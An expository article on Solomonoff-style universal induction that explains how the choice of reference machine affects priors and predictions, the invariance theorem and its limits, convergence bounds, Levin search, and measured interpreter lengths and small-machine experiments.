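# Reference machines in universal induction: how the choice of machine affects predictions, and how the machine can be updated

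## Universal induction and the reference machine

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. A universal predictor considers every computer program that would have printed the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and bases its forecast on what the programs print next. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which contains four models of inference. One is a Bayesian scheme in which the prior probability of a sequence depends on the length of the input a universal computer needs to print it. Solomonoff offered few rigorous results at the time. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the theory mathematically rigorous around 1970, as Sterkenburg (2026) recounts in *Solomonoff Induction*.

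A program's length depends on its language. A task that takes one instruction in one language may take fifty in another, so the weights also depend on the language. A universal predictor's reference machine, written U from here on, is the language in which it measures length.

### Prediction as the continuation of a string

The theory assumes that the data arrive as a string of bits. A record of wet and dry days can be written with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and other data need only a fixed encoding. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that classification and curve fitting can also be treated as sequence prediction. The string consists of the worked examples followed by the new case without its answer, and the answer is what comes next. Every problem then becomes finding the probability that the next bit is 1, given a string x.

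The machine that runs the programs has three tapes. It reads its program from an input tape, left to right, and cannot go back. It prints on an output tape, also in one direction, and cannot erase. It also has a work tape of unlimited length, on which it can move both ways, write and rewrite. Because input and output run one way, adding bits to the end of a program can never undo what the program has printed. If the bits s make the machine print y, then s followed by any other bits also makes it print y, possibly with more after it.

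A machine is universal if it can run any other machine's programs once they carry a suitable prefix. The prefix is an interpreter that makes the universal machine behave like the other one. Everyday programming languages are universal in this sense, if we ignore the finite memory of real computers. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode a machine as a string. U may be any of these machines.

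### The universal prior

Suppose someone fills the input tape by tossing a coin, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the first l tosses produce a particular l-bit program is 2^(−l). A particular ten-bit program turns up on average once in 1,024 attempts, and an eleven-bit program half as often. Random input therefore makes a short program more likely than a long one, without an added rule for simplicity.

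Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same weight by counting. They treat all strings of some large length L as equally likely. A program of l bits that prints x still prints x whatever follows it on the tape, so all 2^(L−l) strings that begin with the program also print x. These strings are a fraction 2^(−l) of the 2^L total, and this fraction is the program's weight. Shorter programs get more weight because more of the long strings begin with them.

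Some care is needed to avoid counting the same program twice. Call a program for x minimal if it makes U print a string beginning with x, but stops doing so when it loses its last bit. The universal prior, or algorithmic probability, is the sum over these minimal programs:

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where p runs over the minimal programs for x and |p| is the length of p in bits.

P_U(x) is the probability that U, running on random bits, prints output that begins with x. The predicted probability that bit b follows x is P_U(xb)/P_U(x). If the only programs with significant weight that print x are a 10-bit program that then prints 1 and a 13-bit program that then prints 0, the odds are eight to one in favour of 1.

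In ordinary probability theory, P(x0) and P(x1) add up to P(x). Here they add up to less, because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. These programs contribute to P_U(x) but not to P_U(x0) or P_U(x1). An assignment of probabilities that allows such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) rescales the probabilities of the two continuations at every step so that they do add up, and shows that the rescaled predictor has a smaller error bound. Some writers have tried to interpret the missing probability, for example as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg finds this strained, since one could encode the end of the world in the data like anything else. He regards the semimeasure mainly as a technical device that the theory needs for reasons given below.

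### One pattern, two languages

A toy example shows how much the language can matter. The eight bits 01101010 fit the rule "print 1 at position n if n is prime, otherwise 0", since 2, 3, 5 and 7 are prime. They also fit the rule "print 01, then repeat 10 forever". For the ninth bit, the prime rule gives 0 and the repeating rule gives 1.

Suppose two languages each have sixteen symbols, so each symbol takes four bits. Both have symbols for printing a 0, printing a 1, repeating for ever and ending a block. Language A also has a symbol that tests whether a number is prime. The prime rule takes four symbols in A (count upwards, test, print the result, end), or 16 bits, and the repeating rule takes six, or 24 bits. The shorter program has 2^8 times the weight, so a predictor that uses A gives odds of about 256 to one in favour of a 0.

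Language B has some other operation in place of the prime test. A programmer must build the test out of loops and remainders, which brings the whole program to perhaps fourteen symbols, or 56 bits. The repeating rule still takes 24 bits. The shortest program in B that gives a 0 spells out all nine digits, which takes 36 bits. A predictor that uses B therefore predicts a 1, at odds of roughly 4,000 to one. The two languages lead to confident but opposite forecasts from the same data and the same theory.

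Eight bits are very little data, and more would settle the matter. If the ninth bit is 0, the repeating rule drops out of both sums.

### Complexity and description length

The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on U. A thousand nines in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A typical random string of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself. (Authors differ on whether the program must stop after x or may go on printing. For most of what follows it makes no difference.)

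Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest program usually supplies a large part of the sum, and Rathmanner and Hutter treat P_U(x) as roughly 2^(−K_U(x)). Sterkenburg notes that the two can differ by more than any constant factor. The difference can also matter in practice when several programs of nearly equal length compete. Methods that keep only the best one then put too much confidence in its predictions, according to Solomonoff in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*.

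Most real data mix pattern and noise, so it helps to describe them in two parts. The first part describes a model, a rule that assigns probabilities to data. The second part encodes the data x using the model, which takes about −log2 μ(x) bits if the model μ gives x probability μ(x). The total length of the two parts is called the two-part description length. Suppose a bent coin gives 900 ones in 1,000 tosses. Writing out the tosses takes 1,000 bits. If it takes 20 bits to state the model "ones come up nine times in ten", the tosses then take about 469 bits, for a total of about 489 bits.

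The same two quantities appear in the universal prior. Solomonoff describes an equivalent way to build it, up to a constant factor, by mixing all the predictors that a program can describe. Each predictor's weight is its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the past data. The negative logarithm of this weight is a two-part description length, so the predictor with the shortest two-part description has the most influence.

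Only the 20 bits that state the model depend on U, because once the model is fixed, the other 469 bits are the same on every machine. On a machine so awkward that the model took 600 bits to state, the total would be 1,069 bits, and it would be shorter to copy out the tosses without learning anything about the coin.

### Why nobody can compute the prior

Computing P_U(x) exactly would require a complete list of the minimal programs for x. A program that has run for a million steps without printing x might print it at the next step, or never, and Alan Turing's halting problem rules out any general procedure for telling which. But one can approximate P_U(x) from below by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, adding 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a new minimal program p prints x. The total never falls and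 gets as close to P_U(x) as one likes, but nobody can tell how far it still has to go. Solomonoff compares this with the travelling salesman's problem on a large map, where it is easy to tell which of two routes is shorter but impractical to find out how far either is from the best.

Predictions are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such totals. The estimates of both totals rise at different and unknown speeds, so the estimated ratio can move in either direction, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Leike and Hutter first showed in 2015 that no procedure can approximate these ratios from below, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof.

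No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, one can construct a sequence whose next bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The predictor's error is then at least one half at every step. Yet a program can generate the sequence, so a universal predictor would learn it. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. The argument also explains why universal induction uses semimeasures. The construction defeats any computable probability distribution meant to cover all the others, but the wider class of semimeasures that can be approximated from below contains members that cover the whole class.

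Solomonoff takes the argument as good news. A predictor that can learn every computable pattern has to be incomputable, so he finds incomputability acceptable and considers approximations good enough for practical work. Sterkenburg objects that anyone who uses an approximation must decide when to stop improving it. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on some sequence. Sterkenburg is right that the guarantee of learning every computable pattern does not carry over to anything that runs on a computer. Whether a particular approximation predicts well on data that people care about is a separate, largely empirical question.

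### Levin search

Approximating the prior means finding programs of high weight, but most candidates are useless or never stop. Levin published a method for such searches in 1973. Levin later traced it to the universal algorithm that Kolmogorov and Solomonoff had used to define complexity. A similar construction gives a search method that is optimal up to a constant factor. It applies wherever a quick test can recognise a solution, such as a function that turns given inputs into given outputs or a proof that a checker will accept.

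Solomonoff, in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), uses a gambling house to explain the order in which to try programs. Every bet there has the same prize, but bet i wins with probability p_i and costs d_i dollars. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before winning should take the bets in decreasing order of p_i/d_i, the chance of winning per dollar. If the bets are programs and the dollars are running time, the best order is by probability of success per second. Nobody knows a program's running time before running it, but Levin search gets around this problem.

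1. Choose a small time limit T.
2. Run each program for at most T times its prior probability p, and test what it produces.
3. If no program passes the test, double T and go back to step 2.

When T is 16 steps, a program of probability 1/4 runs for four steps, a program of probability 1/16 runs for one, and less likely programs don't run yet. When T doubles to 32, the first two programs run for eight steps and two steps, and programs of probability 1/32 run for one. A program stuck in an endless loop does little harm, because the search moves on once the program has used its allotted steps.

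The probabilities add up to at most one, so a round with limit T takes at most T in total. Let t be the time needed to run and test the solution, and p its probability. The search succeeds in the first round where T reaches t/p. Each round is half as long as the next, so all the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one. If the last T is close to t/p, the whole search takes about 2t/p, which is the figure Solomonoff gives. T can overshoot t/p by up to a factor of two, so 4t/p is the safer bound.

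Trying every possible answer in turn would also succeed eventually, but *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) points out that this takes time exponential in the length of the answer. Levin search takes time exponential only in the length of the program that finds the answer, and a short program may print a very long answer.

The difficulty still comes entirely from the factor 1/p. Solomonoff gives the example of a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has probability 10^(−16), which corresponds to a program of about 53 bits. Finding it would take about three hundred years. If its program were half as long, its probability would be 10^(−8) and the search would take under two minutes.

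### Two questions about U

Halving a program's length could come from finding a better program or from using a language in which the useful operations are already short, so the reference machine matters for search as much as for prediction. Solomonoff treats the choice of reference machine U as a way to encode what a researcher already knows, by "inserting low cost definitions of concepts" that seem likely to be useful. However, Sterkenburg reports that many regard the arbitrariness of this choice as a main challenge for the theory.

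One question is how much the choice of U matters. The standard answer is the invariance theorem, which limits the increase in any complexity from a change of machine to a constant number of bits. But in the example of the primes, a few dozen bits were enough to reverse a forecast. The other question is whether U has to be chosen by hand, or whether a predictor could start from a plain machine and rebuild it after each task, so that what it has learned can be expressed briefly in the next task.

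## The invariance theorem and what it guarantees

Suppose two people apply universal induction to the same data, one with reference machine U and the other with V. The invariance theorem limits how much the complexities and universal priors defined by the two machines can differ. Solomonoff gave an informal argument for it in 1964, and Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966) reached it independently, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) recount in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*.

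### The proof

V is universal, so it has an interpreter for U. This interpreter is a fixed bit string u such that V(up) = U(p) for every program p, where up is u followed by p. If U runs Lisp and V runs Python, u is a Lisp interpreter written in Python. Its length |u| depends on the two machines but not on p or the data.

The proof for Kolmogorov complexity takes four steps.

1. Let p be the shortest program that prints x on U, so |p| = K_U(x).
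2. Since V(up) = U(p), the program up prints x on V.
3. The length of up is |u| + |p| = |u| + K_U(x).
4. The shortest program for x on V is no longer than up, so K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |u|.

The proof for the universal prior goes back to the coin tosses.

1. Feed V random bits. They begin with u with probability 2^(−|u|).
2. If they do, V treats the remaining bits as U would. Those bits are random too, so the output begins with x with probability P_U(x).
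3. The chance that both things happen is 2^(−|u|) P_U(x).
4. Other inputs may also make V print x, but they can only add to the total, so P_V(x) ≥ 2^(−|u|) P_U(x).

U is also universal, so it has an interpreter w for V, and the same steps give K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |w| and P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−|w|) P_V(x). If both interpreters are 1,000 bits long, the two complexities of any string are within 1,000 bits of each other, regardless of the string's length, and the two priors are within a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301, of each other.

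The constant matters less as the string grows: over a million-bit string, 1,000 bits come to a thousandth of a bit per symbol. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, accepts that the constant may be large but considers it irrelevant for long enough strings. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which would determine the complexity of a text like *War and Peace* fairly precisely. These arguments assume that we fix the two machines first and then consider longer and longer strings. Sterkenburg points out that if we instead fix the string and then choose the machines, the difference between them can be any size, and people have built machines that give very odd predictions.

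The proof doesn't require U to be universal. For any machine M, V has a prefix that makes it behave like M, so P_V dominates P_M, meaning that P_V(x) is at least a fixed fraction of P_M(x) for every x. Every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below comes from some machine M (apart from a technicality about the empty string), so P_V dominates all of them, including every computable probability distribution. The guarantees about prediction all follow from dominance.

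### A limit on the total loss

One way to score a forecast is by its log loss, which is −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that then occurred. A forecast that gave this bit probability 1/2 loses one bit, and a forecast that gave it 1/1,024 loses ten. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to P_V(x), so their losses add up to −log2 P_V(x). Taking logarithms in the inequality for the priors therefore gives:

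total loss using V ≤ total loss using U + |u|.

This holds for every string, whatever its source. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the predictor that uses V can fall at most 1,000 bits behind the predictor that uses U, however long the data run. But that still allows V's predictor to make a hundred forecasts that each give the actual outcome a probability of about one in a thousand, when U's predictor was nearly certain of that outcome.

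If a deterministic program generates the data, dominance also limits the number of mistakes. If a k-bit program on U prints the whole sequence, P_U(x) is at least 2^(−k) for every x that begins the sequence. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, P_U(x) at least halves. It starts at 1 and can't fall below 2^(−k), so this happens at most k times. A 100-bit program allows at most 100 such mistakes, and moving to V with a 1,000-bit interpreter raises the limit to 1,100. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows by similar reasoning that the amounts by which the probabilities of the correct bits fall short of 1 add up to at most k ln 2, or about 69 when k is 100.

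### Solomonoff's convergence bound

Many sources, such as a bent coin, are random, and the best possible predictor of a random source knows only the probabilities. Suppose a computable probability distribution μ generates the data. Let k be the length in bits of its shortest description on U, meaning a prefix that makes U turn random bits into data distributed according to μ. Write μ_i for the true probability that the i-th bit is 1, given the bits before it, and P_i for the probability that the universal predictor gives. Solomonoff proved that

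E Σ (μ_i − P_i)² ≤ (k ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35k,

where the sum runs over all predictions, and E denotes the average over the sequences that μ might generate. The proof needs only dominance and a standard inequality.

1. By dominance, P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−k) μ(x), so ln(μ(x)/P_U(x)) ≤ k ln 2 for every x that μ can generate.
2. Average the left side over sequences from μ. The result is the relative entropy of the two distributions, and since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, it splits into a sum with one term per prediction.
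3. Each term is at least twice the squared error of that prediction (Pinsker's inequality). Twice the expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most k ln 2.

If a source has a 100-bit description on U, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 35. If V can run U's programs using a 1,000-bit interpreter, the interpreter followed by the same description gives a 1,100-bit description of the source on V, and the bound rises to about 381.

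These totals are easier to grasp as a number of bad predictions. A prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such predictions is at most the bound divided by 0.01, or about 3,470 with U and 38,100 with V. If someone made one prediction a day and all the bad ones came at the start, they could last nine and a half years with U and 104 years with V. The bound also allows the bad predictions to be spread over a much longer record.

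Both figures are upper limits, and the true errors may be far smaller. V may also have its own short description of the source, in which case the interpreter adds nothing. In either case the sum of the squared errors is finite, so the errors must approach zero. Solomonoff notes that the squared error must shrink faster than 1/n, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

The bound limits the average error, so the error on some data could be larger. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, prove a stronger result using the Hellinger distance, which for each prediction is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the true and predicted probabilities of the two possible bits. The expected total over all predictions is at most k ln 2, again about 69 for a 100-bit source, and the chance that the total exceeds this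 by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For that source, the chance of a total above 90 is therefore less than one in 30,000.

### Close probabilities, different predictions

The invariance theorem compares the probabilities that two machines assign to a whole string. Each machine's prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, P(xb)/P(x), and these ratios can differ widely between machines even when the probabilities are close.

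Suppose the interpreters between U and V are four bits long, so that the two priors always agree within a factor of 16. After some data x, let P_U(x1) be 0.009 and P_U(x0) be 0.001, and let P_V(x1) be 0.001 and P_V(x0) be 0.009. The priors differ by a factor of nine on each string, which is within the limit. But the probability that the next bit is 1 is 90% under U and 10% under V.

Disagreements like this can't all move the ratio P_U(x)/P_V(x) in the same direction forever, because it would eventually leave the range that the theorem allows. But the ratio can move up and down within that range indefinitely. Hutter and Muchnik used this to construct two universal priors, at least one of which never converges to the right predictions for a particular sequence.

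The sequence passes every computable test of randomness for a fair coin, so the right prediction is always 1/2. The construction starts with any universal prior P and a semimeasure q that a program can approximate from below. Along the sequence, q keeps switching between the fair-coin probability and half of it. The second prior is P' = (P + q)/2. If the predictions from P approach 1/2, the ratio of P to the fair-coin probability changes less and less from one bit to the next. But q keeps jumping, so the predictions from P' do too. The predictions from at least one of the two priors therefore don't approach 1/2. We can't tell from this argument which one, but Hutter and Muchnik also construct a specific prior that gives the next bit a probability of at least 2/3 at a fixed share of the steps.

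Building on this work, Sterkenburg proved in a 2018 dissertation that for every universal machine there is another and a sequence on which their predictions never converge. The dissertation also corrects a 2016 paper in which Sterkenburg had "rather carelessly" inferred from invariance that any two universal priors agree in the long run. A fair coin produces a sequence like Hutter and Muchnik's with probability zero, so the result doesn't affect forecasts in practice. But it means that long-run agreement doesn't follow from invariance alone.

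Conversely, two priors can converge in their predictions even though the probabilities they assign to the whole data sequence never approach each other. Sterkenburg describes two universal priors that each put a weight of 0.9 on a different computable sequence. On the sequence that the first prior favours, its probability for the data never falls below 0.9, while the second prior's probability drops to 0.1 or less once the two sequences differ. Yet both priors give the next bit of that sequence a probability that approaches 1.

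If the data come from a computable source μ, the predictions from U and V converge with probability one to those of μ, and therefore to each other. The convergence bound also limits their total disagreement. The squared difference between two predictions is at most twice the sum of their squared errors, so in the example with 100 and 1,100 bits the expected sum of squared differences is at most 2 × (35 + 381), or about 832. There is no such result for data from an incomputable source, although the limit on the total log loss still holds. The argument also requires the exact priors, which nobody can compute, and Neth (2022) stresses in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations do not always converge.

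### Three kinds of universal machine

The proof of the theorem relies on a particular sense of "universal", in which one fixed prefix is enough to run all of another machine's programs. A machine can imitate every other machine without meeting this condition. Bédard describes a machine W that can run any other machine's programs, but only if each program is written in unary, as a row of 1s whose length is the program's number in a list of all programs. A 20-bit program needs more than one million 1s, and a 21-bit program needs more than two million. No constant bounds the extra length, so the invariance theorem fails for W.

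Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, which puts a hyperprior over reference machines, separates three properties that writers have called universality.

- A machine is surjective if it can print every string, given the right input.
- It is optimal if its prior dominates the prior of every other machine.
- It is universal by adjunction if it has a prefix for every machine that makes it behave like that machine. This is what "universal" means everywhere else here.

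Universality by adjunction implies optimality, as the coin-toss proof above shows. Optimality implies surjectivity, because a prior that dominates all the others can't give any string probability zero. Neither implication works in reverse.

A machine that copies its input to its output is surjective, since it prints any string when given that string. But it gives every n-bit string the probability 2^(−n), so it predicts 1/2 for the next bit whatever came before, even after a million zeros. A machine that prints zeros forever, whatever its input, gives n zeros probability 1. To be optimal, the copying machine would have to give n zeros at least some fixed positive fraction of that probability for every n. It is not optimal, because 2^(−n) shrinks towards zero as n grows.

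The difference between optimality and universality by adjunction is subtler. It comes from *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011), which compares the universal prior with the weighted mixture of predictors that Solomonoff treated as equivalent to it up to a constant factor. This universal mixture covers all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and its weights are positive and can also be approximated from below. Wood and colleagues proved that the class of universal priors and the class of universal mixtures are the same, apart from the empty string.

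To turn a universal prior into a mixture, sort the programs for U by the prefix they begin with. If the prefix for machine M_i is u_i, the programs that begin with u_i contribute 2^(−|u_i|) times M_i's own prior, so

P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|u_i|) P_{M_i}(x), where i runs over all machines.

We can also build a machine from a desired mixture by writing each weight as a sum of powers of two and assigning prefixes of matching lengths. For example, a machine with weight 0.375, which is 1/4 + 1/8, gets one prefix of two bits and another of three. Because the weights add up to at most one, we can choose the prefixes so that none is the beginning of another. The machine that reads these prefixes has exactly the desired mixture as its prior. Choosing a reference machine is therefore the same as choosing prior weights for all the hypotheses, as Sterkenburg also emphasises.

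Some optimal priors are not mixtures of this kind. Every universal machine can run any program p and stop it after n bits of output. So for any x, some fraction of the programs that print x print nothing more, and P_U(x) is greater than P_U(x0) + P_U(x1). Wood and colleagues show that the difference is at least a fraction c·2^(−K(n)) of P_U(x), where n is the length of x and c is a positive constant that depends on U.

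An optimal prior without this gap is easy to construct. We can take any optimal prior, halve its probability for every string of two or more bits, and set the probabilities of the one-bit strings 0 and 1 to 1/2 each. The new prior still dominates everything, with constants half as large. But it has no missing probability at the first bit, so it can't be the prior of a machine that is universal by adjunction. As Young explains, it belongs to a machine that always prints a first bit and therefore can't imitate one that never prints anything.

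The proof uses only dominance, so an optimal prior of this kind has the same type of convergence bound as any other. When the dominance constant is c, the bound has ln(1/c) in place of k ln 2. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra structure of the standard priors helps prediction.

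## What the theorem leaves open: short data, large constants and computable approximations

The invariance theorem doesn't restrict the choice of machine, so someone who has seen the data can choose a universal machine that makes any forecast they like.

### A machine with a built-in forecast

Let x be the data so far, y any finite continuation, and U any universal machine. A machine V that strongly favours y after x needs only two rules:

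- If the first input bit is 0, print x, then y, then nothing more.
- If the first input bit is 1, run U on the rest of the input.

V is universal, because any prefix that makes U behave like another machine does the same on V with a 1 in front. On random bits, V follows each rule half the time. So for any string z,

P_V(z) = 1/2 + P_U(z)/2 if xy begins with z, and

P_V(z) = P_U(z)/2 if it does not.

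Both x and xy meet the first condition, so the probability that y follows x is

P_V(y|x) = P_V(xy)/P_V(x) = (1 + P_U(xy))/(1 + P_U(x)) ≥ 1/(1 + P_U(x)).

Suppose x is a patternless record of twenty wet and dry days with P_U(x) = 2^(−20), and y is a hundred days of rain. Then P_V(y|x) is greater than 0.999999. Someone who put a hundred dry days into V instead could predict those just as confidently. Complexity can be manipulated in the same way. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that for every string there is an optimal interpreter on which its complexity is zero.

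By the standards of the invariance theorem, V is an excellent machine. Every program for U runs on V with one extra bit, so K_V(z) ≤ K_U(z) + 1 for every z, and the total log loss using V is never more than one bit above the loss using U. V's predictor can make such an overconfident forecast and stay within this bound because it loses so little on the first twenty days. It gives x a probability of just over one half, for a loss of about 1 bit, while U's predictor loses 20 bits on the same days. Suppose the next day is dry, and U's predictor gave that a probability of one half. U's total rises to 21 bits. V's predictor loses about 21 bits on that day alone, for a total of about 22.

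After the dry day, the two predictors agree exactly. The data no longer match the beginning of xy, so P_V is half of P_U for the data and for every continuation, and the factor of one half cancels in the ratio P_V(zb)/P_V(z). If all hundred days are wet, the built-in program has no more output, and V's predictions, once rescaled to add up to one, are again the same as U's.

So for any short record, we can get any forecast by choosing a suitable machine. But once we fix V, its built-in forecast can fail only once. A designer could build in more false forecasts by reserving more programs for them. U's programs would then need a longer prefix, and the length of this prefix limits the total excess loss.

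The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar difficulty in 1955. Call an emerald "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the next one. Neth gives a version for programs, in which a "gruesome" machine needs a longer program to print zeros forever than to print ten zeros followed by ones. V is a machine of this kind, and the definition of universality does not exclude it. Neth adds that long-run convergence gives no reason to prefer green to grue after a finite number of emeralds.

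### Does background knowledge help?

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that a machine like V exists for any short x, but reply that real forecasts rarely start from a short x. A forecaster has background knowledge, which we can write as a string b. We can either put b in front of the data and predict the continuation of bx, or give b to the machine as extra input and measure each hypothesis's complexity by the length of its shortest description given b. They consider the two methods nearly equivalent. In the extreme case, b would contain all scientific knowledge, every forecast would continue a very long string, and the choice of U would hardly matter.

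Length alone doesn't give this protection. The construction of V also works with bx in place of x, and the built-in forecast is even more confident because P_U(bx) is smaller than P_U(x). But the machine has to be more elaborate, because V must now contain the whole record, and so must any interpreter w that makes U behave like V. By the invariance theorem, P_U(bxy) ≥ 2^(−|w|) P_V(bxy), and P_V(bxy) is at least one half, so |w| ≥ −log2 P_U(bxy) − 1. If U gives the record a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), the interpreter takes at least 999,999 bits. Nobody would arrive at such a machine without already having the record. The reply therefore works against machines that people chose before seeing the record, provided that the interpreters between those machines are short compared with the information in the record.

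However, a long record may contain little information. Suppose b consists of n ones. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the probability that the next bit is 0 is at most a constant times 2^(−K(n)), because a program that switches to 0 at that point must specify n. On a convenient machine, K(n) is at most 20 to 30 bits for numbers near a million. If u and w are the interpreters between U and V, changing the machine can multiply this probability by up to 2^(|u|+|w|), so interpreters that total 40 bits are enough to remove the guarantee, even after a million identical observations.

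A richer record rules out more rival hypotheses, but not every hypothesis of this kind. "All the laws of science hold until the record ends, and then they change" fits the whole of b. Its description is only a few bits longer than that of the laws, since it adds just the date and the change, and on an unfriendly machine it may be shorter than that of the laws.

Background knowledge helps most when it makes the true source easy to describe. For data from a computable source μ, Rathmanner and Hutter bound the expected total of future errors after a record b of length n by (K(μ|b) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ|b) is the length of the shortest description of μ given b. In their example, a source repeatedly shows the same image, which has a complexity of about a million bits. Before the first showing, the bound is on the order of a million. After it, "repeat what you have just seen"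 fully describes the source, and few errors can remain.

Similarly, if the record includes a manual for U's language, a predictor that uses V doesn't need a |u|-bit interpreter for U. It can use a short program that finds the manual in the record and follows it. A library of all scientific knowledge would contain many such manuals, so the differences between ordinary programming languages would mostly disappear. The constant in the bound would remain. It depends on V and can be large if V makes it awkward to look things up. The forecaster also has to choose how to encode the library as a string of bits, which Neth notes is another source of language dependence.

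### How long real interpreters are

Whether a given record is long enough depends on the size of the interpreters, which people have measured for a few very small languages. Tromp (2006) wrote interpreters for two of them in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*. Lambda calculus is a notation in which everything, including data, is a function. Tromp writes 00 for defining a function, 01 for applying one function to another, and a row of 1s followed by a 0 for a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged takes four bits, 0010. Combinatory logic has no variables and builds every function from two fixed ones, S and K. Tromp writes these as 00 and 01, and uses a 1 for each application.

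A later web page, Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus*, adds an interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions. The table also includes two interpreters by other people that Tromp uses for comparison.

| Language interpreted | Interpreter written in | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Lambda calculus | 124 |
| Lambda calculus | Lambda calculus | 210 |
| Combinatory logic | Combinatory logic | 263 |
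| Brainfuck | Lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 |
| Brainfuck | Brainfuck | 1,269 |
| Turing machines | Roger Penrose's code for Turing machines | 5,495 |

When the two languages are the same, the figure gives an idea of how compactly the language can express an interpreter. It is not an invariance constant, since no translation is necessary.

Tromp uses the 124-bit interpreter to derive what he describes as the first concrete instance of the invariance theorem. It states that the complexity of an object in lambda calculus is at most 130 bits more than its complexity in combinatory logic. The other six bits connect the interpreter to its input. He gives a constant of 617 bits for the opposite direction, without a proof. Both constants are upper limits, and someone may find shorter interpreters. The universal machine for lambda calculus shrank from 236 bits in 2006 to 232 bits on the later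 page.

These constants agree with Kolmogorov's guess of hundreds of bits for reasonable machines, although Tromp designed both languages to have short interpreters. By the convergence bound, 130 bits add at most 45 to the expected sum of squared errors, and 617 bits add at most 214. For a predictor with years of detailed data, the added error could be small per prediction.

The constants are large compared with the length of a single hypothesis. Tromp's later page gives a 167-bit lambda calculus program that prints the endless sequence marking which numbers are prime, the pattern behind the rule in the opening example. Using an interpreter to translate from lambda calculus to combinatory logic could add 617 bits, almost four times the length of the program, which would lower the hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of about 10^186.

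The two constants total 747 bits, so for these languages the limit on a sudden switch after n ones doesn't constrain predictions until K(n) exceeds 747. That requires a record longer than about 2^700 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a worst case. Both languages have short programs for repeating a symbol, and nobody has shown that they disagree about long runs of ones, but the invariance theorem alone doesn't rule out such a disagreement.

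### Running every small machine

Constants of this size make the theorem useless for strings of ten or twenty bits. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, concede that the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Zenil, Delahaye and others have tried to address the problem by experiment. If many different machines rank short strings in the same order of complexity, the choice of machine may matter less in practice than in the worst case.

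Their method uses Levin's coding theorem, according to which K(x) is within a constant of −log2 m(x), where m(x) is the probability that a random program prints x and stops. One can therefore estimate K(x) by running many small machines and counting how often they output x, instead of searching for the shortest program for x. A string that accounts for one in 1,024 of the outputs gets an estimated complexity of 10 bits.

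An early comparison, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), ranked strings by how often Turing machines produced them, and separately by how often cellular automata did. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. The paper reported that the two rankings were strongly correlated, though some strings were in a different order, and suggested that the method might give a definition of complexity for short strings "independent of any constant".

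The later experiments were exhaustive. A Turing machine with n states and two symbols has a table with 2n entries. Each entry either halts the machine, in one of two ways, or picks one of 4n combinations of symbol, direction and next state, so there are (4n + 2)^(2n) such machines. In *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings*, Delahaye and Zenil (2011) covered all 11,019,960,576 machines with four states. Any of these that halts on a blank tape does so within 107 steps, so they could identify every machine that runs forever. Their results include every string of up to eight bits.

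In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) went on to five-state machines, of which there are about 2.66 × 10^13. They used symmetries to reduce the number to about 9.7 trillion, and stopped each machine after 500 steps, although at least one five-state machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. The outputs included every string of up to 11 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits. The researchers take the similarity between the four-state and five-state results as evidence that the method is robust. The four-state machines are included in the five-state set, but make up only about one in 2,400 of the total, too few to explain the similarity. However, both sets use the same kind of machine, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of changing the language.

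Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, tried a very different language, IMP2, which has numbered memory locations, arithmetic, if-statements and while-loops. They proved that IMP2 is optimal, which earlier work had only conjectured for the small Turing machines. Then they ran every program of up to 40 bits, which took about 52 hours on a desktop computer.

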